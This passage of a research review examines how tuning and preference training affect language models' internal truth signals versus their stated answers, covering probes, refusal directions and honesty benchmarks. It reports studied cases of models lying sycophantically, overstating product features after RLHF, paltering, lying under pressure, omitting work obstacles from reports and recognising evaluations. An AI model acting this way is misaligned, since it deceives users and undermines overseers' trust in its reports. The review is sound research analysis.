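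Repeating the third step for every layer and token gives a map of the positions that matter. In the Llama family, the base model's maps correlated with those of the two tuned versions at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. One set consisted of facts taken from the instruction-tuning data, and its correlations were also about 0.998. In Mistral the correlations were above 0.96, except for the supervised version on negated statements about Spanish words. That version was so inclined to answer TRUE to these statements that the method couldn't locate anything.

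These numbers are less decisive than they seem. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the correlation largely measures whether the same few positions stand out. Those positions were the subject, the object and the last token, which are likely to matter in any model reading such a sentence. The paper gives no correlation between Llama and Mistral for comparison. The values at single positions also differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

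When Du and colleagues replaced hidden states in one model with those from the other, states from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that the tuned model still uses the base model's representations but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

They then fitted truth probes by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives accuracies for Llama.

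| Test statements | Base probe on base | Supervised: refitted / frozen probe | Instruct: refitted / frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 84.5% / 85.3% | 94.7% / 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 98.5% / 98.9% | 95.2% / 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.0% / 93.1% | 88.7% / 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 96.0% / 95.6% | 98.8% / 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 94.9% / 97.0% | 96.2% / 95.1% |
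| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 77.6% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 80.9% |

A probe fitted to the base model was 89.5% accurate on that model, on average, and 93.2% accurate on the Instruct version. A probe refitted to the Instruct version scored 92.7% there. Tuning therefore did not move the truth direction much or make it harder to read. The original probe can outperform the refitted one because neither was trained on the kind of statement used in the test.

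Most of the improvement from base to Instruct comes from the statements about cities. The same base probe classified them much more accurately in the tuned model, but the probe has no constant term to set the cut-off, so a shift in the average hidden state could raise accuracy without improving the ranking of the statements. AUCs would have shown whether the ranking improved.

Surface wording probably doesn't explain these results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well wording alone predicts truth in an earlier collection of sets of true and false statements, several of which Du and colleagues also used. On most of these sets, a classifier using only short word sequences did little better than guessing.

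Adding or subtracting the truth direction in the hidden states also pushed the model's output towards TRUE or FALSE. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 in the Instruct version, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct version's own direction.

The frozen and refitted probes also performed about equally on Mistral's Instruct version. But Du and colleagues left out the supervised Mistral model because its results in the probe test were no better than guessing. That model had done well on all but one of the sets in the earlier test, which included worked examples. Tuning may have made its truth signal harder to read, at least without such examples, so leaving it out weakens the general conclusion.

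A frozen probe can also fail because tuning has rotated or stretched the hidden states without removing any information. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) accounts for this by fitting a linear map between two models' hidden states before applying the probe. In tests on four base models and tuned models, probes for correctness on TruthfulQA and for positive or negative sentiment transferred in every direction when the map was fitted partly on prompts from the task. When the map was fitted only on general text, probes for ARC, a set of school science questions, transferred poorly into base models.

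### The refusal direction as a comparison

Du and colleagues applied a similar method to refusals, which provides a useful contrast because the truth result would mean little if every direction survived tuning. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and measured how often a response began with a phrase such as "I can't".

The Llama Instruct version refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the Instruct version's own direction made it refuse all harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8% of them. The method can therefore detect a direction that tuning has changed.

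Some continuity remains between the base model and its tuned version. Adding the base model's direction to the supervised version made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model itself refused 21% of harmful requests, so tuning had some refusal behaviour to build on.

### When a model gives in to the user

Ying and colleagues report that post-training reorganises how models represent truth, which seems to contradict the finding that the truth direction survives it. They studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

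To collect examples, the researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's option, they labeled the new answer a lie. In the matching honest examples, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. The 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model switched in only 8.5% of cases.

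The team fitted probes on ordinary true and false claims of four kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction) and tested them on the sycophantic answers. These probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers limited the size of the probe's weights more tightly, so the result is less certain for those models.

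Both findings can hold because they compare different pairs of directions. Here is an invented example with two-number hidden states:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for factual truth | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction for sycophantic lying | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.98) |
| Cosine between the two | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Du and colleagues found that the factual direction in the base model was similar to the one in the tuned model. Ying and colleagues found that the factual and sycophancy directions within each model were further apart after tuning. Both findings can hold, because tuning can leave the factual direction where it was and move only the sycophancy direction. Consistent with this, Ying and colleagues found that probes for one kind of ordinary truth still worked well on the other kinds in the chat models.

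The chat models also retained information about sycophantic answers. A probe fitted on such answers detected them almost perfectly in the 70B model, and a single probe fitted on all kinds of data also did well on each. A researcher who used only a factual probe would see its AUC fall from 0.74 to 0.62 after tuning and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer encoded this information.

The label "lie" also assumes that the model still treats its first answer as true. It may instead have accepted the expert's opinion, in which case a factual probe that rates the new answer as true is working correctly. The Llama model switched more often when its first answer was low-confidence or wrong, which suggests that the expert's opinion sometimes persuaded it. But the results were similar when the analysis included only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

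### Predicting what a tuned model declines to say

A refusal creates another kind of gap, since the model gives no answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether the withheld content can still be decoded. They asked Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Yi-6B for numerical estimates that tuned models tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation.

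The researchers gave each base model a neutral sentence that named only the country, occupation or person, and recorded the hidden state at the end. They trained a linear probe to predict the base model's own estimates from these states. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the tuned model's hidden states, and compared the probe's predictions with the estimates the tuned model gave once they had got past its refusal.

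For many attributes, the frozen probe did about as well as one fitted on the tuned model. It worked best for countries, less reliably for occupations, and often poorly for political figures and invented names. Where it failed, the probe fitted on the tuned model often failed too, so there may have been no stable estimate to find.

The researchers measured the agreement by correlation, which would stay the same if every prediction were 10 points too high. They also reported the best layer for each attribute, which makes the results look somewhat better than a layer chosen in advance would.

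These probes recover the answers the model would give, which may not be true. Many of the attributes have no reliable correct value, and some of the estimates are probably stereotypes. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that tuning can stop a model from stating an association without removing or relocating it. The tuned model's choices between two countries or occupations also tended to match the probe's predictions, which suggests that the association can still influence other answers.

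### Grammar in 101 languages

The studies so far tested whether an internal signal survives tuning but didn't measure how the gap changes. Chen and Jumelet (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, although both of their scores use the model's output. They tested six model families on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair has an agreement error, such as "Many details remains to be worked out".

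The sentence score is how often the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The question score is how often the model picks the correct sentence when asked which of the two is grammatical. Guessing would score 50% on both. Chen and Jumelet call the difference between the two scores in a tuned model the "inarticulate gap", because the model's probabilities favour the right sentence but its answer does not. The table gives averages over all languages, first for the base model and then for the tuned version, and the gaps are calculated from these averages.

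| Model | Sentence score | Question score | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 77.3% → 68.0% | 49.6% → 54.7% | 27.8 → 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.4% → 74.4% | 60.0% → 65.6% | 21.4 → 8.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.5% → 77.9% | 65.9% → 72.2% | 17.7 → 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% → 79.5% | 73.2% → 74.0% | 11.0 → 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% → 79.2% | 54.5% → 57.3% | 26.4 → 21.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% → 78.2% | 70.2% → 50.7% | 2.1 → 27.5 |
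| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% → 76.1% | 84.4% → 82.3% | 1.2 → −6.2 |

In Gemma 3, the gap shrinks with both size and tuning, but for different reasons. From 1B to 27B, both scores rise, and the question score rises faster. Tuning raises the question score but lowers the sentence score. At 27B, tuning narrows the gap by 5.6 points, of which 4.7 come from the lower sentence score and 0.9 from the higher question score. In Gemma 4 31B, tuning lowers both scores, and the gap still disappears.

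The sentence score may have fallen after tuning because of the chat template rather than because tuning damaged the model's grammar. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain sentences but tuned models on sentences inside the template. Even a short introduction that named the language, written in that language, raised the largest models' sentence scores by about 2 points on average, compared with an average fall of 3.5 points after tuning. Tuned Gemma 4 31B also answered 82.3% of the questions correctly, more than its sentence score of 76.1%, so it must still encode grammar that the sentence score misses. Scoring the tuned models on plain sentences as well would show how much of the fall comes from the template.

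Some of the loss follows a pattern that a change of format alone wouldn't obviously produce. In Gemma 4 31B, 14.5% of the pairs went from right to wrong after tuning, and 2.9% went from wrong to right. The lost pairs tended to be ones where the base model had only weakly preferred the correct sentence. But even among pairs with equally strong preferences, losses were more likely in languages with little text on the web.

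The gap itself also varies by language. Chen and Jumelet grouped the languages by how much web text exists in each:

| Languages | Gap in base Gemma 3, 1B → 27B | Gap in tuned Gemma 3, 1B → 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with the most text, such as English | 47.3 → 7.0 | 22.9 → 3.8 |
| 38 with much text, such as Dutch | 41.0 → 8.2 | 19.8 → 4.4 |
| 20 with less text, such as Welsh | 24.0 → 16.2 | 15.3 → 9.4 |
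| 36 with little or none, such as Gothic | 12.1 → 11.9 | 3.5 → 4.7 |

The small gaps in the last group don't mean the model expresses its knowledge well in those languages. The tuned 27B model's sentence score there was 61.7%, so the gap would be only 12 points even if the model guessed on every question.

### Whether the gap begins in pretraining

Chen and Jumelet argue that the gap arises in pretraining. Base models already have a gap, and languages with large gaps before instruction tuning tend to have large gaps afterwards (rank correlation 0.60).

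Neither observation is conclusive. The base version of Gemma 3 1B scored 49.6% on the questions, which is what a model that didn't understand the task would score, and the questions came without worked examples, so part of the base gap is the format problem. The correlation is also hard to interpret because a language with a sentence score near 50% can't have a large gap in either version, while English can have one in both. This limit would produce some correlation even if the two gaps had separate causes.

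Qwen 3 is an exception. The 8B base model had almost no gap, but after tuning its sentence score rose by 6 points and its question score fell to chance. The 4B model's gap also widened, from 12.8 to 21.3 points, while the 14B model's barely changed. A misplaced cut-off could explain the 8B result, because a tuned model that nearly always picked the same option would score about 50%. The tuned models also ran without the written reasoning they normally use. Whatever the cause, a gap can open during post-training even if the base model had almost none.

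The base versions in the logic test are better evidence that the fault begins before instruction tuning, because it shows in the base model's output scores as well as in its low accuracy. But this evidence covers only one bias in one small model.

### What changes inside and what changes only in the answers

Instruction tuning mostly preserves a model's internal signal of whether a plain factual statement is true. If a tuned model answers factual questions better, it is most likely making better use of information the base model already encoded. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes worked best at the same layer before and after tuning, but their scores fell less steeply in the final layers of the tuned models, so the signal stayed readable closer to the output.

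*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar link when models choose which software tool to call. In the last layer steered, a tool's internal direction was 1.5 to 1.9 times more closely aligned in tuned models than in base models with the direction that raises the matching token's output score. The smallest base model (270 million parameters) had more tool-specific internal features than its tuned version, but steering it was ineffective. Although these results concern tool choice rather than truth, they show how tuning can strengthen the connection between a hidden state and an answer without adding information.

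Tuning alters the refusal direction inside the model, moves the signal for sycophantic answers away from the one for factual truth, and adds representations that the base model can't use. But a refusal can change the model's answer without removing the information behind it, since the base model's probe can still read some of the withheld estimates. A study that counts refusals as wrong answers will therefore report a gap that developers created on purpose.

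We don't yet know how much tuning changes the gap for factual knowledge. Du and colleagues measured the internal signal but not the accuracy of the models' answers, and Chen and Jumelet measured two kinds of output but no hidden states. Only Du and colleagues' supervised models let us separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. The supervised Llama refused 99% of harmful requests, so refusal doesn't require preference training. No comparable test shows which stage causes sycophantic answers to diverge from factual truth.

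## Checking whether preference training separates statements from beliefs

Preference training could push a model's statements away from what it encodes, because the reward depends only on the text it produces. Suppose customers rate a shopping chatbot highly when it says a product has the feature they want. The model can get more reward by saying this more often, without changing its internal estimate of whether the product has the feature.

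Researchers can test whether preference training separates a model's statements from its beliefs by measuring two things before and after training. The first is the model's estimate of a fact in response to a neutral question, and the second is the claim it makes to a user about the same fact. If the estimates stay accurate while the claims get worse, training has separated the two. If the estimates get worse too, that may explain why the claims did.

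### An index of how closely claims follow beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made this comparison for two Llama models. Their title uses a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. To measure that indifference, they compare a model's belief *p*, the probability it gives to a statement being true, with its claim, which is either yes or no. Their Bullshit Index is

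index = 1 − |r|

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means the two are uncorrelated.

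Suppose a model's beliefs that four products have a certain feature are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These invented claims would give the following results:

| Claims about the four products | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the only change is that the model has a lower threshold for saying yes. The index rises from 0.05 to 0.27, even though the model's claims still follow the order of its beliefs. The last row shows systematic lying, which gets the same index as honesty, so a study also has to report the sign of r.

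The index can also rise when the claims stay the same. If the model keeps answering "yes, yes, no, no" but its beliefs change to 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the index is 1. A higher index after training therefore doesn't show whether the claims or the beliefs changed.

### What a shop assistant claimed before and after training

In the marketplace task, a model plays a shop assistant with three products to offer. The assistant has information about their features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. Liang and colleagues varied the assistant's information about that feature in the cheapest product. Praising the cheapest product is the easiest way to please a customer, so the incentive to overstate should be strongest there. Another language model then classified the assistant's claims about the feature.

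They ran 3,600 of these scenarios on Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Both models already replied like chat assistants before this RLHF, so the comparison isolates preference training better than most comparisons of base and tuned models do. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Llama-3-8b, before → after | Llama-2-7b, before → after |
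|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the assistant had no information on whether the cheapest of three microwaves had one. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b said that this feature was not clearly specified. After RLHF, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

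The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355) on the original 1,200 scenarios. Cramér's V, which measured the association between Llama-3-8b's claims and the information it had been given on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became largely indifferent to the truth.

That conclusion combines two changes, as the second row of the invented example did. The model now says yes far more readily, and its claims also separate products with the feature from products without it less well. Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate the second change on its own:

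d′ = z(rate of yes when the product has the feature) − z(rate of yes when it lacks the feature)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and d′ is 0 when claims are unrelated to the facts. For the rates in the table, d′ falls from 2.34 to 1.55 for Llama-3-8b and from 1.61 to 1.05 for Llama-2-7b. By this measure, which assumes normally distributed scores, the claims separate the two kinds of product about a third less well. The rest of the change comes from a lower threshold for saying yes. A model with a lower threshold can still mislead customers, but it uses the facts, so it isn't truly indifferent to them.

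Counting false claims also misses paltering, which means misleading someone without stating anything false. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the benefit customers got from their purchases. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed. These estimates depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as paltering. In a separate check, that model agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% of cases, and the raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance.

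### Whether the beliefs changed too

Liang and colleagues measured belief by asking the model directly whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and reading the probability of the first token in its reply. This measure is therefore an output score, much like P(True). Because the study compares two kinds of output, it can't show whether the hidden states held information that neither output expressed.

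The facts were also in the prompt, so a correct belief here shows that the model can use information it has just read. The questions about spouses and record labels in *Inside-Out* tested what models had stored in training.

Within these limits, the models' claims clearly changed after RLHF, but Liang and colleagues report that the models' beliefs mostly stayed the same. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* describes the trained model as "uncommitted" to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. As evidence, Liang and colleagues compare claims made at similar levels of belief. After RLHF, the models asserted more often that products had the feature, especially when the measured belief was low.

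This supports a separation, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the beliefs were before and after training. If RLHF had made the beliefs less accurate, claims would also have become more common at low levels of belief, because some products with the feature would now have low scores. Calculating the AUC of the belief scores in each version of the model, using only products whose information settles the question, would test this. A stable AUC would show that the model still ranked the products correctly while it misdescribed them to customers.

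Products with unspecified features need separate treatment because the belief question offered only yes and no, with no option for "unknown". Claiming that such a product has the feature is unjustified, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the model's belief.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a second set of scenarios, which seems to show near-total indifference in widely used models. But this analysis included only scenarios in which the product or service had a known flaw, so an accurate model's beliefs would all be close to "yes, it has this flaw". A correlation needs variation, and with so little of it the index could be near 1 even for a model that usually disclosed the flaw. (The correlations printed next to these indices are ten times too large for the formula, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.)

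### Calibration before and after preference training

Preference training can also distort the probabilities that such studies treat as beliefs. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that a preference-trained model's answer probabilities looked badly calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after such training, and found that the average error rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

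These results became well known as signs that preference training makes models overconfident. But Kadavath and colleagues found that one temperature adjustment repaired most of the damage. For a yes-or-no question, the adjustment is

p = sigmoid(logit margin ÷ T)

With T = 2.5, the value they used, a stated probability of 99% becomes 86%. Every probability moves towards 50%, but their order stays the same. Most of that model's loss of calibration therefore came from overly extreme probabilities, which still ranked its better answers above its worse ones.

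Later in 2023, Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence several preference-trained models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. These models are old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones, but the finding still matters for measurement. The Bullshit Index depends on the values of the probabilities as well as their order, so overconfidence alone can change it without changing an AUC for the belief scores.

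### Honesty under pressure

A model that gives more true answers may know more, or it may be more willing to say what it knows. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate these possibilities with 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates pressure to state something false, and record its statement.
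2. Ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, record that it has no belief.
4. Compare the belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and the statement with the belief to measure honesty.

A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the tested model's belief. If the model repeats a false belief under pressure, the answer is inaccurate but honest. A language model extracted the statements and beliefs from the responses, and its final labels matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

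Of ten leading models from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples. The remaining responses were evasive or came from models without a consistent belief, and these must have made up at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses.

It is debatable whether all these lies are failures of honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to produce misinformation. A model that complies may be following the user's instructions without trying to deceive them. Ren and colleagues count these cases as lies because the text could mislead other people. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether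 it had lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases, so the model could usually recognise that its statement was false.

### Honesty and training compute

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that scale improves the knowledge models encode but doesn't stop them from lying.

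The fall in honesty is less certain than the rise in accuracy, because the honesty score is the share of all examples in which the model did not lie. A model isn't counted as lying when it has no consistent belief, and the researchers found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. In a hypothetical case where a small model has beliefs on 50% of the examples, a large one has beliefs on 90%, and both lie in 40% of those cases, their lying rates would be 20% and 36%, although they are equally honest about what they believe. To correct for this, comparisons of model sizes should divide the number of lies by the number of examples with a belief.

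Training compute also correlates with the developer, the release date and the kind of post-training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 lied in 53.5% and 42.9% of examples, respectively, and size can't explain the difference because they share a base model. Their post-training differs, and R1 reasons before it answers. This fits Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends more on developers' choices in fine-tuning than on ability gained in pretraining.

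MASK measures each model only once, so it can't show how preference training changed any of them. A developer could find out by running it on checkpoints from before and after that stage. These runs would also measure any change in accuracy, which is missing from the marketplace study.

### Obstacles missing from work reports

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

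This evidence describes behaviour but doesn't measure a gap, because it doesn't pair each report with a separate score for what the model encoded when it wrote the report. The model may have encoded that the file was missing but left it out, judged it unimportant, or no longer encoded it by the end of a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't establish deception.

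A general instruction presumably doesn't name the missing file, so a model that reports the file after receiving one must have had access to that information. But the instruction may have led the model to check the record of its work again and find the obstacle then.

A closer test would be to ask the model neutrally, after each report, whether anything had blocked its work. If it answered correctly after an incomplete report, that would show a difference between two outputs, as in MASK. To show a gap between what the model encoded and what it reported, researchers would also need to probe its hidden states as it wrote the report. Neither test could link the gap to preference training unless researchers ran it before and after that stage, since GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra may differ in many other ways.

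The summary quoted by Mowshowitz also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than it does in ordinary use, and the test would then underestimate the gap between what the model encodes and what it says.

### When training aims at honesty

Training can also bring statements closer to beliefs. Ren and colleagues tried this on two Llama 2 models using LoRRA. They recorded each model's hidden states for the same text under an instruction to be honest and under one to be dishonest, and took the difference. They then trained a small set of added weights to shift the hidden states in the honest direction without any instruction. Unlike preference training, LoRRA trains the hidden states directly.

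| Change in honesty score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | +12.2 points | +8.8 points |
| LoRRA | +6.6 points | +13.1 points |

For the smaller model, adding a sentence to the prompt reduced lying more than the training did. Neither method eliminated lying, and both models were already old when Ren and colleagues tested them. The scores count evasive answers as not lying, so part of the improvement could come from models avoiding the question instead of stating what they believed.

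Changing what people rate may also help. A customer who rates the shop assistant right after the conversation doesn't yet know that the microwave lacks a quick-start button. The *Machine Bullshit* project page describes a remedy in which raters first see a simulation of what happens after the purchase, so a false promise no longer earns a high rating. Its developers, who include Liang, report that this greatly reduced the misalignment caused by ordinary RLHF. If so, the inflated claims in the marketplace came from rewarding satisfaction too early, and preference training need not separate statements from beliefs when raters can see whether the statements were true.

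## Measuring what reinforcement learning on correct answers does to recall

Unlike preference training, RL on correct answers checks each answer against a known correct one, so it should bring a model's answers closer to what the model encodes. Since 2025, several research groups have tried it on factual questions, such as who composed a piece of music. A model can rarely work out the answer to such a question by reasoning alone, so it usually has to have stored the fact.

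If accuracy rises, the training may have improved access to stored facts or taught the model new ones, so a useful experiment has to distinguish between the two.

### How the training loop works

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used a common RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, in this case five, sampled at temperature 1.
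2. Another language model, here Qwen2.5-72B, compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software computes an advantage for each answer:

   advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

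If one of the five answers is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect in that round.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers seems better suited to helping a model recall facts it already encodes than to adding new ones, because the model never sees the reference answer and learns only from its own attempts.

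### Ruling out newly learned facts

A right answer to a test question is weak evidence if the same fact came up in training, so Yang and colleagues found the training questions most similar to each test question and had a language model judge whether any of them tested the same fact. They removed 310 overlapping questions from the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

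The rule has a loophole, because two questions can share an answer without sharing a fact. A question about who wrote the Harry Potter series could stay in the test even if a training question asked who created Hermione Granger. Rewarding "J.K. Rowling" in training might then make the model more likely to give that name in the test.

The researchers also told the models to give a single short answer without writing out any reasoning. Finally, they sampled up to 256 answers to each test question before and after training, to see whether the models could already produce the right answers beforehand.

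### How much accuracy improved

The table shows accuracy before and after RL for three instruction-tuned models. Each model trained separately for each test.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
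| SimpleQA (very hard questions) | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, including SimpleQA, where little changed. Without SimpleQA, the average relative gain is about 36%, or 10 percentage points.

They attribute the SimpleQA result to a lack of rewards, since the models gave so few right answers at the start. But models trained on the other tests, where rewards were plentiful, didn't reliably improve on SimpleQA either. Models of this size probably haven't stored most of the facts needed for SimpleQA.

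The gains on Natural Questions also held up in larger Qwen2.5 models. The last three columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Size | Before → after | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 12.7 | 59% | 16% |
| 14B | 25.2% → 41.9% | 16.6 | 66% | 22% |
| 32B | 27.9% → 42.1% | 14.1 | 51% | 20% |
| 72B | 34.6% → 49.6% | 15.0 | 43% | 23% |

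The relative gain falls from 7B to 72B while the gain as a share of errors rises, so whether larger models benefit more again depends on the measure. The 72B model still gained 15 points, which is clearer evidence that size had not removed the recall problem. After RL, the 7B model was almost as accurate as the 72B model was before it, so on this test one round of RL improved accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in size.

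### Other ways to train on the same questions

Yang and colleagues compared RL with three alternatives. Supervised training used the reference answers. DPO, the preference method, paired each reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled answers from the latest model and trained it on only the correct ones. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

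| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +1.4 | +1.3 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO | +0.7 | +1.6 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | +4.9 | +3.6 | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| RL | +14.4 | +9.3 | +6.5 | −0.1 |

RL beat supervised training by a wide margin on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but on PopQA supervised training produced four-fifths of RL's gain. In Qwen, the two methods scored nearly the same on PopQA, at 22.1% and 22.3%.

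Taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before RL hardly helped, because a vote can't select a right answer that appears in only a few samples. Replacing GRPO with PPO, another RL algorithm, gave similar results.

Training on one test also raised accuracy on the others, apart from SimpleQA, but this transfer may depend on the setting. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried what appears to be the same method on questions that require combining several facts, with some related facts in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four other tests rose only from 27.6% to 27.9%.

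### Whether the answers only became easier to grade

A model can score higher by learning to phrase its answers the way the grader expects. In *Beyond Reasoning*, human annotators checked the grading model by judging 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grading model accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a rise of 14, while the annotators accepted 56 and 64, a rise of only 8.

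The grading model never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, so the trained models hadn't learned to fool it. But it wrongly rejected 11 answers before training and 5 after, which suggests that part of the measured gain came from clearer answers. With only 100 answers at each stage, the size of that part is very uncertain.

Phrasing is unlikely to explain most of the gain on Natural Questions. Supervised training on the reference answers also shows a model how to phrase its answers, and it added only 1.4 points. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched the reference wording exactly, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points.

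### Sampling many answers before and after

The sampling test uses a measure called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each sample has a chance *p* of being right, then for a single question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises *p* for one question from 0.04 to 0.48:

| Number of samples, k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
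| 1 | 4% | 48% |
| 16 | 48% | almost 100% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 100% |

The trained model is as likely to find the right answer in one sample as the original model is in 16, but with 256 samples the difference disappears. If the original model could never produce the right answer, *p* would be zero and the first column would stay at 0% for any number of samples. Curves that converge therefore suggest that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, while curves that stay apart suggest that training made new ones available.

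The real curves for Natural Questions look much like the first case. One or two answers from a trained model included a correct one about as often as 16 or 32 answers from the untrained model. The difference between the models narrowed substantially as the number of samples approached 256.

This supports the explanation that training improves access to stored facts, but it doesn't prove that the model had stored every fact it eventually produced. In 256 attempts, a model can guess some answers by luck, particularly years or common names. The trained model may also vary its answers less, which would lower its curve at large *k* and bring it closer to the original model's.

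### Which failed questions the training repaired

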